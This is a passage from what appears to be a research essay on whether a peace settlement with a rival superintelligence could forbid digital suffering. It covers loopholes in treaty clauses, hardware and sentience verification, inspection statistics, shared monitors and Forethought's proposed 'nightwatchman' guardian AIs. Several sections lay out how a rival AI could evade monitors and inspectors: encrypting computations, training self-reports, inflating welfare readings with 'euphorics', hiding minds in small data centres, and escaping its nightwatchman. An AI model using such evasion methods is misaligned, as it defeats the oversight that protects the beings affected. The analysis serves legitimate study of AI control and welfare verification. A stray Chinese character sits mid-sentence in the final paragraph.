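Forbidding the rival to create any sentient beings would prevent the largest potential harm. It would also prevent any good lives the rival might have created, and it would not protect existing inhabitants, who would need an exemption to have children. The rival may itself be sentient, in which case the ban would stop it from copying itself, which it might need to do to govern 40 star systems. If the parties exempted its copies, it could get around the ban by classifying sentient workers as parts of itself.

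A requirement to use non-sentient substitutes is narrower. The rival could build as many workers as it liked, but only from designs that both sides accepted as incapable of feeling. The rival would probably agree to this more readily, because it would keep its workforce. But scientists don't know whether some valuable kinds of intelligence require feeling. If they do, the rival would have to do without them, and it might decide that it was being offered too little in return.

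These terms protect different groups, so a settlement would probably need several of them. Existing humans mainly need a minimum standard of welfare, protection from killing, and a right to leave. Requiring non-sentient substitutes for digital minds that don't exist yet would prevent far more suffering than promising to treat those minds well.

### A mind that agrees to suffer

A critic of the ELYSIUM proposal devised a thought experiment in which an AI causes terrible suffering without breaking any rules. Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he wants an ethical AI to build his utopia, and he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve, who lives elsewhere, is a heretic. Under the rules, any mind that Bob's AI creates must enthusiastically consent to its creation, and nobody may torture it.

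The AI designs OldSteve, a version of who Steve would have become in certain circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. He then suffers horribly because of how his own mind works, without anyone doing anything to him. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and would be horrified. The AI can make many copies of OldSteve, with slight variations, and keep them alive for a very long time.

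The critic assumes perfect enforcement, so better policing would not help. The critic also thinks that fixing this loophole would not be enough, because an AI much cleverer than the people who wrote the rules could find others that no human would think of. The critic compares this to keeping a clever AI in a human-built box. If it matters that the AI stays inside, people should avoid building one that wants to get out.

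The first reply was that the AIs checking for aggression could be as powerful as the AIs serving individuals. That doesn't help if the checkers only apply the written rules, since Bob's AI has obeyed them. It works better if the checkers also help to write the rules. In a settlement, the human side would have a superintelligence to draft its terms, so the contest would be much more even than one between a superintelligence and human lawyers. But the rival would still have an advantage, because it could study the finished text for as long as it liked.

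The proposal's defender also suggested a "cosmic block" to keep Bob's AI from knowing that Steve existed. The critic answered that this could mean erasing a large part of Bob's memory. The defender conceded that even with the block, the AI might create OldEve, who resembles Steve closely enough to satisfy the same desire. The block could therefore protect Steve from a targeted threat without preventing the suffering of a substitute like OldEve. It would also come too late for a rival that had already fought a war against humans.

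Another suggestion was to extend Scott Alexander's rule for children in the Archipelago to every new mind. This would help a mind that had consented out of ignorance, but OldSteve could understand the alternatives perfectly and still believe he had a duty to stay. The defender admitted that no sharp line separates unwise consent to torture from willing submission.

The law sometimes deals with this by prohibiting an arrangement even when the person consents to it. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an online essay about who should own space, notes that people cannot sell themselves into slavery, even voluntarily. A settlement could treat consent to a life of severe suffering the same way. The case for doing so is stronger for OldSteve than for an adult human, because the AI that wanted his consent also designed his mind.

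The defender's best reply was to add a test of how much of a being's existence is miserable. That would catch OldSteve, who suffers most of the time. The test works because it forbids a state as well as an act, so it has the same problems as other bans on states. A clever AI could look for a mind that suffers just under the limit, or in a way the test doesn't measure.

Another proposal would let people stop any computation they objected to by surrendering as many resources as it used. Both amounts would then be destroyed. A critic pointed out that ten people with modest needs could give up most of what they owned to wipe out nine people they disliked. The scheme also fails if the person who would object never learns about the computation. It would be ruinous in a settlement, because the human side would have to destroy one of its own star systems for every one it freed from suffering.

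None of these replies refutes the critic's broader claim that an AI looking for ways to hurt someone will eventually find one the rules allow. But an indifferent rival would look for loopholes only where suffering saved it resources, and it would have no reason to prefer OldSteve to a contented worker who was just as productive. The loophole argument therefore applies most strongly to rivals that value suffering or use it as a threat. With those rivals, limits on territory and computing power matter more than the wording of the terms.

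### Drafting a clause

Suppose the human side begins with a single sentence:

> The rival shall not torture any sentient being in its territory.

The rival could comply and still fill its territory with suffering. It could say that the robots' pain was a by-product of good engineering, that OldSteve suffered of his own accord, or that its digital workers were not sentient. It could also send its victims to a ship just outside the border. A second draft closes most of these gaps by forbidding a state, ignoring consent and following the rival wherever it goes:

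> The rival shall not create or keep any being that may be sentient in a state of severe suffering, whether or not the being consents.

The rival could comply with this draft by killing, just as it could with a demand to end the suffering of wild animals. If a woman in ceded territory had a kidney stone, killing her might be cheaper than curing her. The rival could also keep a trillion workers in moderate distress, on the grounds that none of them was suffering severely. And it could build minds of an entirely new kind, then dispute for years whether they might be sentient while they went on suffering. A third draft deals with existing and future beings separately:

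> The rival shall not cause severe or prolonged suffering in any being that may be sentient, even if the being consents, and shall not kill or alter anyone to comply. Except for the children of existing inhabitants, it shall create new minds only from designs that both sides have approved as incapable of suffering.

Under the earlier drafts, the rival could build anything the terms did not forbid, so it only had to find a gap. The second sentence requires it to get each design past a reviewer who will assume the worst, and OldSteve would never pass. The rival could still submit a design that seemed harmless and suffered only under unusual conditions, so the protection would depend on whether the reviewer could detect this.

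The third draft has other weaknesses. The rival could let people starve and claim that it had not caused their suffering. It could also claim that a huge new network of workers was an extension of its own mind rather than a new mind. The human side could abuse the clause too, by rejecting every design and crippling the rival's economy. A rival that foresaw this would refuse to sign unless the terms limited the grounds for rejection, and each limit could create another loophole.

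### Precise rules or broad standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow explains that a rule takes more work to write, because its drafters have to decide its content in advance, while a standard takes more work to apply, because somebody has to decide what it requires in each case. Rules therefore make more sense for conduct that happens often.

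A rival might run the same few designs a trillion times, which favours rules, but it could also search for gaps in them, which favours standards. Suppose a rule covers 99.9% of the possible designs for minds that would suffer. One of these designs picked at random would have only a one in a thousand chance of avoiding the rule. But a rival that could examine a million of them would expect to find about a thousand that the rule allowed, and it could copy any of those without limit.

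Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for a code of conduct in space, which a guardian AI in each star system would enforce. If the code is too minimal, rogue actors will find loopholes. If it is too expansive and hard to change, it may block moral progress, but if it is easy to change, someone could alter it for the worse. Forethought would settle on a final version only after careful reflection, and let legitimate authorities update it. Two rivals, however, might disagree about which authorities are legitimate.

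How well a standard protects anyone depends on who interprets it. The Convention against Torture, for instance, prohibits "severe" pain without setting a measurable threshold. In August 2002, lawyers at the U.S. Justice Department advised that, under the American law implementing it, physical pain had to be as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure or even death, to count as torture. The department withdrew the opinion in 2004, but by then CIA interrogators had waterboarded prisoners. A rival left to interpret "severe suffering" for itself could define it just as narrowly and inflict pain on a far larger scale.

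Letting the parties interpret the standard together would be better, but its meaning might then shift with the balance of power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises this objection to the agreement between governments in the AI Futures Project's scenario. That agreement bans a way of training AI if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The critique argues that real agreements limit what the parties can bargain over, and that this one only helps the strong use their strength with better information. A standard against suffering would likewise give little protection if the stronger side could redefine suffering whenever it gained an advantage.

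The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a standard with rules. It defines any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Separate lists name chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the agent was not on any list, but the general definition covered it. Members added Novichoks to the lists the following year.

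A settlement could similarly combine a general ban on severe suffering, which would cover minds that nobody had foreseen, with a list of approved designs, which would tell the rival what it could safely build. If the parties learned that an approved design could suffer, they could remove it from the list, and the rival would have to stop making it. They would also need to agree in advance on what would happen to existing minds of that design, so that the rival did not simply delete them.

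The parties could also hand over territory in stages. *AI 2040*'s supplement raises the idea of distributing 10% of the resources in space at once, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* favours such rounds because people can correct mistakes between them. If a settlement gave the rival four of its 40 systems first, the parties could revise a badly drafted clause after it had done at most a tenth of the damage it could do across all 40. The intervals would have to be much shorter than a century because digital minds might live far faster than humans. The rival would also worry that its neighbour would invent complaints to keep the remaining land, and after the last handover the neighbour would have no land left to withhold.

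A tribunal with half its members appointed by each side would probably deadlock on the hardest disputes, so the terms should specify what happens while a dispute is unresolved. The safest default would be to leave the disputed design unbuilt. So that the human side objects only when it thinks the risk justifies the expense, it could pay the rival for each year of delay and recover the payments if the design proved capable of suffering.

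## Could anyone tell whether the terms were being kept?

A ban on suffering gives the rival little reason to change its conduct if nobody can tell when it breaks the ban. Inspectors would have to find the creatures or running programs in its territory, then decide whether they were sentient and whether they were suffering. Governments have decades of practice at finding things other governments want to hide, but nobody has a proven way to judge sentience or suffering in software.

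Humans would be the easiest to check on. Inspectors can assume a person is sentient and ask about the rival's conduct, as Calonder did in Upper Silesia, provided the person can answer in private. Animals cannot answer, but researchers can observe how they behave. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a test for lasting changes in an animal's behaviour after something harmful happens to it, and for whether painkillers reduce those changes. Fish often pass this test, but many fail a different one, for brain structures like those that process pain in humans. The parties would therefore have to agree on a test even for animals.

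### Finding the hardware

Arms inspectors mostly count large objects. The New START treaty, in force between the United States and Russia from 2011 to 2026, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and let each inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Long-range missiles are hard to hide, and a side that hid a few would have gained very little.

Small data centres are hard to detect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how small a data centre has to be to escape notice, measuring its size in H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs heavy cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. One program for spotting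 data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every site below that. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owners actively hide them.

Those limits might be good enough for an agreement about training dangerous AI, which currently takes a great many chips, but they are far too loose for an agreement about suffering. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match a human brain, given the right software, and one H100 can do about that many. If so, the container could hold 100 minds running at human speed. Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million existing AI chips may have no traceable owner, enough to run about as many minds. A superintelligence would presumably have much better chips.

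Counting chips as they leave the factory would work better than searching for them afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips and another, ASML, makes all the machines that print them. A rival superintelligence would probably build its own factories, so its neighbour would need inspectors in them from the start. If the rival agreed to that, a limit on its total computing power would be one of the easiest terms to check. The limit would also cap the number of digital minds, regardless of what they turned out to feel.

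### What is the hardware doing?

Finding a data centre reveals very little about what is running in it. Forethought imagines a deal in which Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl, who lives on Earth. From space, computers running Earl would probably look much the same as computers running minds designed purely for pleasure, so Earl could not tell whether Andy was cheating. Minds in agony would be just as hard to distinguish from either. Outside sensors detect heat and electricity use, which depend on how much computing is done and hardly at all on what it represents.

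Even an inspector inside the building might learn nothing if the rival encrypted its computations. With fully homomorphic encryption, a computer processes scrambled data without unscrambling it, so someone who read every chip's memory would see only what looked like random data. The technique has usually slowed programs by a factor of thousands or more. That would make it an inefficient way to run a workforce, but it might suit a rival that wanted to hide a few hostages. The terms could treat any computation that inspectors cannot read as a breach, but the rival would have legitimate reasons to keep some things secret, such as how it defends itself.

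Research on AI treaties suggests ways to check hardware without exposing everything on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which the chips' owner records what each chip did. A verifier reruns some of the listed jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, and the owner then shows that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines checks built into the chips with outside measures such as network taps, sensors and whistleblower programmes.

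A small amount of unexplained computing time would matter much more in a settlement. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the owner accounted for 99% of them, the remaining 2,400 would be far too few to train a leading AI model in any reasonable time, but they could run 100 human-scale minds around the clock.

If the settlement allowed only programs on an approved list, inspectors could check that whatever was running matched the list instead of judging each program themselves. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might let the rival show this without disclosing which approved programs it was using. But an approved program can run another program that it receives as data. A program approved for simulating chemistry could in principle simulate a brain, so reviewers would also have to restrict what the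 rival fed into it.

The published schemes are designed to detect forbidden AI development, and no treaty yet relies on them. The idea that they could be adapted to detect minds is conjecture.

### Is the program sentient?

Someone would still have to decide which designs belonged on the list. The best-developed method is the one Butlin, Long and colleagues used in their 2023 review of features that could indicate consciousness. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), they drew 14 of these indicators from five families of theory. Global workspace theory, for instance, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so one indicator is a similar broadcast inside the AI.

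The latest version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), uses the indicators to inform a judgement of how probable it is that a system is conscious. Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, sets out the arithmetic. When a reviewer finds an indicator,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the indicator if conscious ÷ chance of the indicator if not)

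Suppose the reviewer starts with a 1% probability that the system is conscious, or odds of 1 to 99, and thinks the indicator is ten times as likely in a conscious system as in one that isn't. Finding the indicator raises the odds to 10 to 99, or about 9%. A second indicator of the same strength would raise the probability to about 50% if the two were independent, but would add nothing if it always accompanied the first.

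Koch points out that nobody can check the factor of ten. Researchers would need AI systems they knew were conscious and others they knew were not. They have neither, so they rely on evidence from humans and animals and assume it carries over to machines. The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots* gives a reason to doubt that assumption. It concludes that a brain response some scientists treat as a sign of consciousness in humans would be little or no evidence of consciousness in an AI. Someone who thinks only living things can be conscious would use a factor of one instead of ten and stay at 1%.

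*Methodological issues in consciousness research* warns that different theories can yield conflicting conclusions about the same AI. The rival could therefore choose a theory on which its workers felt nothing, and its neighbour could not prove it wrong. A more cautious rule would reject any design that is conscious according to at least one serious theory, but it would also rule out many useful designs. A superintelligence might find the correct theory, but the evidence it would need may be impossible to get.

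### Is it suffering?

Asking a digital mind how it feels may not reveal the truth, because its maker can train the answer. A rival could presumably train a mind in agony to describe itself as content. Xiao and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a leading model on about 600 questions and answers asserting that it was conscious. The model's stated preferences then changed on 20 subjects that the training had not mentioned, including shutdown and the privacy of its thoughts. A single written instruction, without any training, could have similar effects. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) notes that training on claims of consciousness changed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 more than it changed two open models.

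A model's self-report can also change when only the wording of a situation changes, as *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that researchers who study the insides of AI models may end up building "lie detectors" to check what the models report about themselves. Early attempts have given conflicting results. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) found that several open models denied being sentient and showed no sign of lying. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* describes a study in which such denials did look like lies, but cautions that the models might only be copying human writing.

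Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, report a narrower result that inspectors might be able to use. They trained models to make certain choices and then asked the models about their preferences. When a model's account was accurate, the internal process that produced it resembled the process behind the choices. An inspector could look for that resemblance without understanding the account. However, the method has worked only in a restricted setting.

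Other researchers have searched inside models for states that play the role of pleasure and pain, whether or not anyone feels them. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three of these studies. In one, Anthropic researchers identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to 171 emotions. The patterns shifted as a user reported taking larger and more dangerous doses of a painkiller. But they also tracked the feelings of users and fictional characters, so they may be closer to beliefs about how somebody feels.

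Han and colleagues trained a small model to move through a maze described in text, with rewards on some squares and penalties on others. An internal signal that distinguished reward from penalty also tracked right and wrong answers to mathematics problems. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 56 models which of two conversations had made them happier. They found that different measures of wellbeing agreed more closely in larger models, and that models tried to end bad experiences when they could.

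Williams accepts that all three studies found internal states that respond systematically to events. But the studies have not shown that these states work like pleasure and pain, by making a model seek more or less of something. Nor have they shown that the states belong to the model itself. The model could be tracking the states of a character, as an actor can keep track of a character's pain without being in pain.

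In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) come closer to testing whether such states motivate a model. They had models describe visits to two imaginary zones with meaningless names. While a model processed the text about one zone, they added a pattern extracted from passages about good and bad feelings to its internal activity. They then removed the pattern and asked which zone the model would continue in. In five of the seven models, the pattern affected the choice even when the visible text was identical, so an inspector who read only the transcripts would have missed the cause.

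One of the models also had a tool for switching the pattern off. The model regularly removed a negative pattern, and more often than it removed random ones. But the effect on choices was about as large when the text described somebody else's visit, so the model may have been storing a fact about the zone rather than a feeling of its own. Berg and Kaiser leave open whether the models felt anything.

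Xiao and colleagues doubt that any of these methods can support binding rules, because training can alter a model's internal patterns as well as its words. Several measures might give matching results only because the same training shaped them all. If a safety test misses a real hazard, people eventually notice because someone gets hurt, but a welfare test could miss suffering forever because nothing would expose the mistake.

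*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) offers three tests. Inspectors should check whether several measures agree, and whether the supposed state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. If someone has trained a model to feel better or worse, they should also check whether it still differs from the original model when both receive the same conversation history. These tests could expose a crude fake but could not show that anyone feels the state. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found that models' stated preferences reliably correlated with their behaviour, but were still unsure whether they had measured welfare.

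A rival could also improve the readings just before an inspection. Ren and colleagues have developed inputs called "euphorics" that raise a model's measured wellbeing without reducing its abilities. Inspectors would need unannounced visits or continuous records to catch this.

### How many inspections would be enough?

Suppose that one site in 1,000 violates the terms, and that a test catches half of the violations it meets. Each random inspection then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing the rival. The chance that n inspections all find nothing is

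(1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

which falls to 5% after about 6,000 inspections. If the rival had a million sites, inspectors could visit just 0.6% of them and have a 95% chance of at least one detection. On average they would expose three of the 1,000 violating sites. That would be enough to show that the rival was cheating, but most of the victims would remain undiscovered.

False alarms would make the results harder to use. If the test flagged 1% of sites with no violations, the same inspections would produce about 60 false alarms along with the three real detections, and the rival could dismiss all 63 as mistakes.

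The calculation also assumes that the test's errors are independent. Suppose instead that the test works on half of all designs and always fails on the others, and that the rival uses one design everywhere. Then 6,000 inspections will almost certainly expose the rival if the test works on that design, but no number of inspections will if it doesn't. Inspectors who don't know which design the rival has chosen can't raise their chance of success above 50%. If the rival could try out the test beforehand, it would pick a design that passed, and the chance would fall to zero.

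Tests that all relied on one mistaken theory of consciousness would fail in this way. Inspectors could reduce the danger by using tests based on different theories, but they could not calculate by how much. For digital suffering, there is no evidence even for the assumption that a test catches half of all violations.

Random visits work poorly if the rival concentrates its victims. If every victim were at one site out of a million, inspectors would need about six million visits, or six per site, for the same 95% chance. They would do better to inspect sites in proportion to their computing power, since sites with more of it could hold more minds. Neither method would reach a site missing from the list.

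### Who protects the inspectors?

Inspectors also have to survive to report. Tomasik imagines factions that make agreements at a distant congress and send representatives to each other's galaxies to check compliance, and asks what would stop their hosts from destroying the representatives. The hosts might have to prove at the next congress that they had not interfered, but Tomasik doubts that anyone could verify this.

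The terms could require inspectors to send regular coded signals, with silence counting as a breach. But the rival might capture an inspector and keep sending the signals. Digital inspectors would be especially vulnerable on the rival's hardware, because the rival could pause them, edit them or show them a false scene. They would need their own computers, power and transmitters, which the rival might regard as a military base.

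Distance would delay even an honest report. The nearest star to the sun is more than four light-years away, so news of a breach there would take over four years to arrive. By then, a fast digital mind could have suffered for thousands of subjective years.

Tomasik thinks it might work better to mix the factions in every region, in proportion to their strength, so that each could keep the others in check. They could then settle most matters locally. But one faction might wipe out the others in some region, and Tomasik doubts that the rest of the civilisation could confirm this or send a police force to put it right.

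Mixing the two sides everywhere would defeat much of the purpose of a border, and each could suspect the other's observers of preparing an attack. A more modest version would keep the division of 60 systems to 40 but give each side a small enclave in every system the other held. An enclave would only need to survive a surprise attack long enough to send a message, not be strong enough to win a battle.

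### Could they inspect each other's code or share a monitor?

Two superintelligences might be able to read each other's code and confirm that each intended to keep the terms, a check that human governments cannot make on each other. *Program Equilibrium* (2004), by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, shows that players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma can cooperate in a similar way, by acting through programs that read each other's code. One player submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which gives the other player a reason to submit the same program.

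Tennenholtz's theorem assumes that the code on display is the code that will run. A rival could show one program and use another, or change its program after the inspection. The code might also be unreadable in practice. Researchers can pick out some patterns inside today's models, but they cannot reliably use them to determine a model's goals. And by revealing its full code, each side would show an enemy where it was vulnerable. Superintelligences might be able to overcome these problems, but that is conjecture.

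A jointly built monitor that observes everything but reports only violations would expose much less. Nuclear scientists have built simple devices on this principle. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on an instrument that could measure material in a sealed container and, without revealing the measurements, show a green or red light depending on whether the material met an agreed test. The inspectors had to be sure that the host had not rigged the instrument, and the host that it leaked no secrets. One way to reassure both is to build several copies and let each side choose some at random to take apart.

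A monitor can leak less if it reports less. If it gave a yes-or-no answer for each of a million sites every day, someone who had tampered with it could smuggle out a million bits a day. A single monthly answer for the whole territory would carry at most one bit, but would not reveal where the victims were. The monitor could give the single answer routinely and release a location only when it found a violation.

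Forethought's plan for a guardian AI in every star system depends on building monitors that provably stick to a narrow set of rules. Forethought expects this to become possible, and would probably oppose the plan if it didn't. Identical monitors could all share a bug, while a set of different monitors is more likely to include at least one with a flaw. If every design had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, 40 systems with different monitors would have about a 33% chance of containing a faulty one. With identical monitors, the chance would be 1%, but all 40 would fail together.

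Even a monitor that neither side could corrupt could only use the test for suffering that the two sides gave it. If that test missed some kind of suffering, the monitor would report no violation wherever it occurred.

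## Who could enforce the terms, and what could follow a breach?

Detecting a breach helps the rival's victims only if someone can then make the rival stop. Within a country, courts and police enforce agreements. Two superintelligences of similar strength would have no higher authority to do this, so the side that serves human values would have to enforce the terms itself or agree with its rival to build something that could.

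### Punishment from a long way off

Tomasik places the factions' congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years wide. Representatives sent from the edge as digital signals would take 55 million years to arrive, and the congress's decisions would take another 55 million to travel back. Tomasik estimates that about 10,000 of these round trips could happen before dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of space, pulled the supercluster apart. The estimate does not account for expansion before then.

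Including it makes a large difference. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how many messages can pass back and forth between a home galaxy and a colony before the expansion of space cuts them off:

n = R_max / R − 1/v

R is the colony's distance today, and v is the colonists' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. R_max is the farthest a light signal sent now could ever get, about 16.6 billion light-years. For a colony 55 million light-years away whose founders travelled at half the speed of light, n is about 300, which allows 150 rounds. This limit does not apply inside the Milky Way, which gravity holds together, and Tomasik estimates that a round of negotiation there would take about 100,000 years.

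Such delays would ruin the deal that Forethought imagines between Earl and Andy. Earl uses some of his own resources for what Andy wants, in exchange for copies of himself in Andromeda. If Andy cheats, Earl finds out two million years later. He can then stop providing what Andy wants, but Andy will already have benefited for two million years, and news of the fraud may take even longer to reach Andy's other trading partners.

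Whether a delayed punishment deters anyone depends on how patient they are. Suppose cheating is worth b a year to the rival, and its neighbour pays it p a year to comply. News of a breach and the response to it take T years altogether, and δ is the weight the rival gives each year relative to the one before. The rival does better by complying if

p × δ^T > b

Even a rival that cared equally about every year would have some reason to discount the future, because its neighbour might disappear or lose interest. If it puts the chance of that at one in a million each year, δ is 0.999999, and the payment has to be at least this large:

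| Distance between the two sides | Time for news and a response | Payment needed, as a multiple of the gain from cheating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earth to Neptune | 8 hours | 1.0 |
| Earth to the nearest star | 8.5 years | 1.0 |
| Across the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 1.2 |
| Earth to Andromeda | 5 million years | 150 |
| Centre to edge of the supercluster | 110 million years | more than 10⁴⁷ |

A very patient rival might keep its word across a whole galaxy. But if it cheated, its victims could suffer for 200,000 years before it lost anything, and between galaxies the threat of retaliation is nearly worthless.

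Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, argues that the fear of retaliation could still prevent wars between star systems. Weapons would take decades or centuries to arrive, so the target would have time to check whether an alarm was real. Cold War leaders might have had only minutes to decide whether to strike back. But Korhonen is discussing attacks on the retaliator itself. A threat to start a war on behalf of another power's subjects is less believable, because carrying it out would expose the threatener's own territory to attack. Deterrence would therefore protect a power's own territory better than it would protect the beings in territory it had ceded.

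On Earth or within the solar system, the neighbour could cut off payments the same day, but the balance of power might not last. *How to make the future better* warns that whoever grabs the solar system's unowned resources could gain lasting superiority without a war. A reader commenting on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* makes a similar point about the first party to build a Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors around the sun. A local settlement would have to divide sunlight and asteroids as well as land, or the terms would bind the rival only until it outgrew its neighbour.

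### Could anyone fight their way in?

Defence dominance means that holding territory is much easier than conquering it. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge asks whether it would apply to a war between equally advanced civilisations in two galaxies, assuming nothing travels faster than light. Millidge, who is not a physicist, concludes that an attacker would need far more energy than a prepared defender.

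In a 2026 talk presenting the analysis, Rob Wiblin compares lasers with missiles. Lasers give no warning, but an attacker in Andromeda would see its target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a planet on a predictable orbit but would miss a habitat that kept changing course. Missiles can steer as they approach, but at 90% of the speed of light they could give the defender 250,000 years' warning, and a slight push from a defensive laser would make them miss. Millidge compares attacking a civilisation scattered across billions of moving habitats to punching holes in fog, because such a civilisation would be so hard to destroy.

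Invasion ships have the worst prospects because they have to stop at their destination. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge explaining that they must carry their braking fuel all the way. A ship slowing from half the speed of light, with an exhaust speed of a tenth of the speed of light (about the best fusion could achieve), would need roughly 240 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrived. The exhaust would also reveal the ship's position to the defenders.

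A rescue fleet would have to stop to free anyone, and the rival would have good reason to shoot at it. By Korhonen's figures, a one-tonne craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries about twice the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded, so a transport sent for refugees would be as dangerous to a planet as a missile.

Defence may not always win. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) argued that at the limits of technology some weapon will always overcome any defence, which Stone called a minority view. A self-replicating probe could study a target's defences and redesign itself to beat them. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state, would be worse because it would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In the follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*,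 Stone thinks physics probably favours defence, though it is hard to say by how much. Efficient energy collectors are another weak point because they may be too large to dodge an attack.

These objections offer little hope to anyone who needs rescuing from ceded territory, because they suggest only that an attacker could wreck a defended region. Millidge makes an exception for young civilisations, which a first strike could cripple with few resources. The chance of forcing a way in would therefore be best soon after the settlement and would shrink as the rival fortified its systems. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* concludes more broadly that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Outsiders might then be unable to enter a region full of suffering, however strong the case for intervening.

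### Regions that nobody can reach again

Some territory would eventually pass out of contact. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating has an event horizon, a distance beyond which light sent now will never reach us. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a telescope image of very distant galaxies, have already crossed it, so we will never see them as they are today.

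The same thing would happen to colonies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls everything that we could still influence the affectable universe. Suppose a civilisation spreads through all of it that its ships can reach. Olson shows that the share of this final volume from which a new colony can send even one message home is

1 / (1 + v)³

The founders of a civilisation that expands at 26% of the speed of light can eventually see half of it, but only one-eighth if it expands at close to the speed of light. No one at home could reward a rival for behaving well in the part they can never see, or even learn that it had broken the terms there.

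The human side could respond by asking for the distant regions itself and leaving the rival closer to home. Gravity will hold the Milky Way and its nearest galaxies together, so messages could keep passing between them indefinitely. A rival kept within this group would be easier to watch, but its closeness would also make it more dangerous.

Permanent isolation is not certain, because recent observations suggest that dark energy may be weakening. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fits a simple model to these observations and finds a 93.8% probability that the universe will eventually stop expanding and collapse. That figure depends on the chosen data and prior assumptions, and even if the universe does collapse, it will happen too late to help anyone suffering today.

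### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought concludes that enforcement in space has to be local and prevent violations, because punishment would come too late. In August 2026 it proposed that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", an idea it developed from a passing remark in the AI Futures Project's supplement on governing space. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which does nothing beyond protecting people and property and enforcing contracts.

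The nightwatchman would enforce a short universal code: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. It would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that nobody in the colony could ever defeat it. To keep that advantage, it might have to monitor industrial growth and check that every new superintelligence either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. It would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman aboard. It or a trusted delegate would also need to audit how the colony used its computers. Colonists could ask it to enforce their contracts with people in other star systems, and it might collect taxes.

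An early lead would not be enough. If the nightwatchman started ten times as strong as the colony, and the colony's industry doubled every year, the colony would catch up in less than four years unless the nightwatchman grew too or restrained the colony's growth.

Legitimate authorities could update the code. For example, a universal vote might add a prohibition, or someone might discover a new way to destroy the universe and warn every nightwatchman about it. Updates cannot travel faster than light, so a nightwatchman on the far side of the galaxy could keep permitting a painful kind of mind for up to 100,000 years after people elsewhere had recognised the pain. In a settlement, each update would presumably need both sides' approval. That would stop either side from using updates to take over, but it would let the rival veto any new protection.

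Forethought raises several objections to its own plan. The plan could lock in a bad code, and Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists AI-enforced institutions among the developments whose effects could last extremely long. A flaw shared by every nightwatchman could endanger every colony at once. The surveillance might have to cover every large industrial facility, which some people would find incompatible with freedom or privacy. Even then, the nightwatchmen could miss a great deal of suffering. For example, one looking for suffering on an astronomical scale might ignore a shipping container that held 100 tormented minds.

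The plan also calls for 100% reliability, because small risks add up over time. If each of the rival's 40 star systems had a one-in-a-billion chance每 year of escaping its nightwatchman, the chance of at least one escape would be about 4% over a million years. At least one escape would be almost certain over a billion years.

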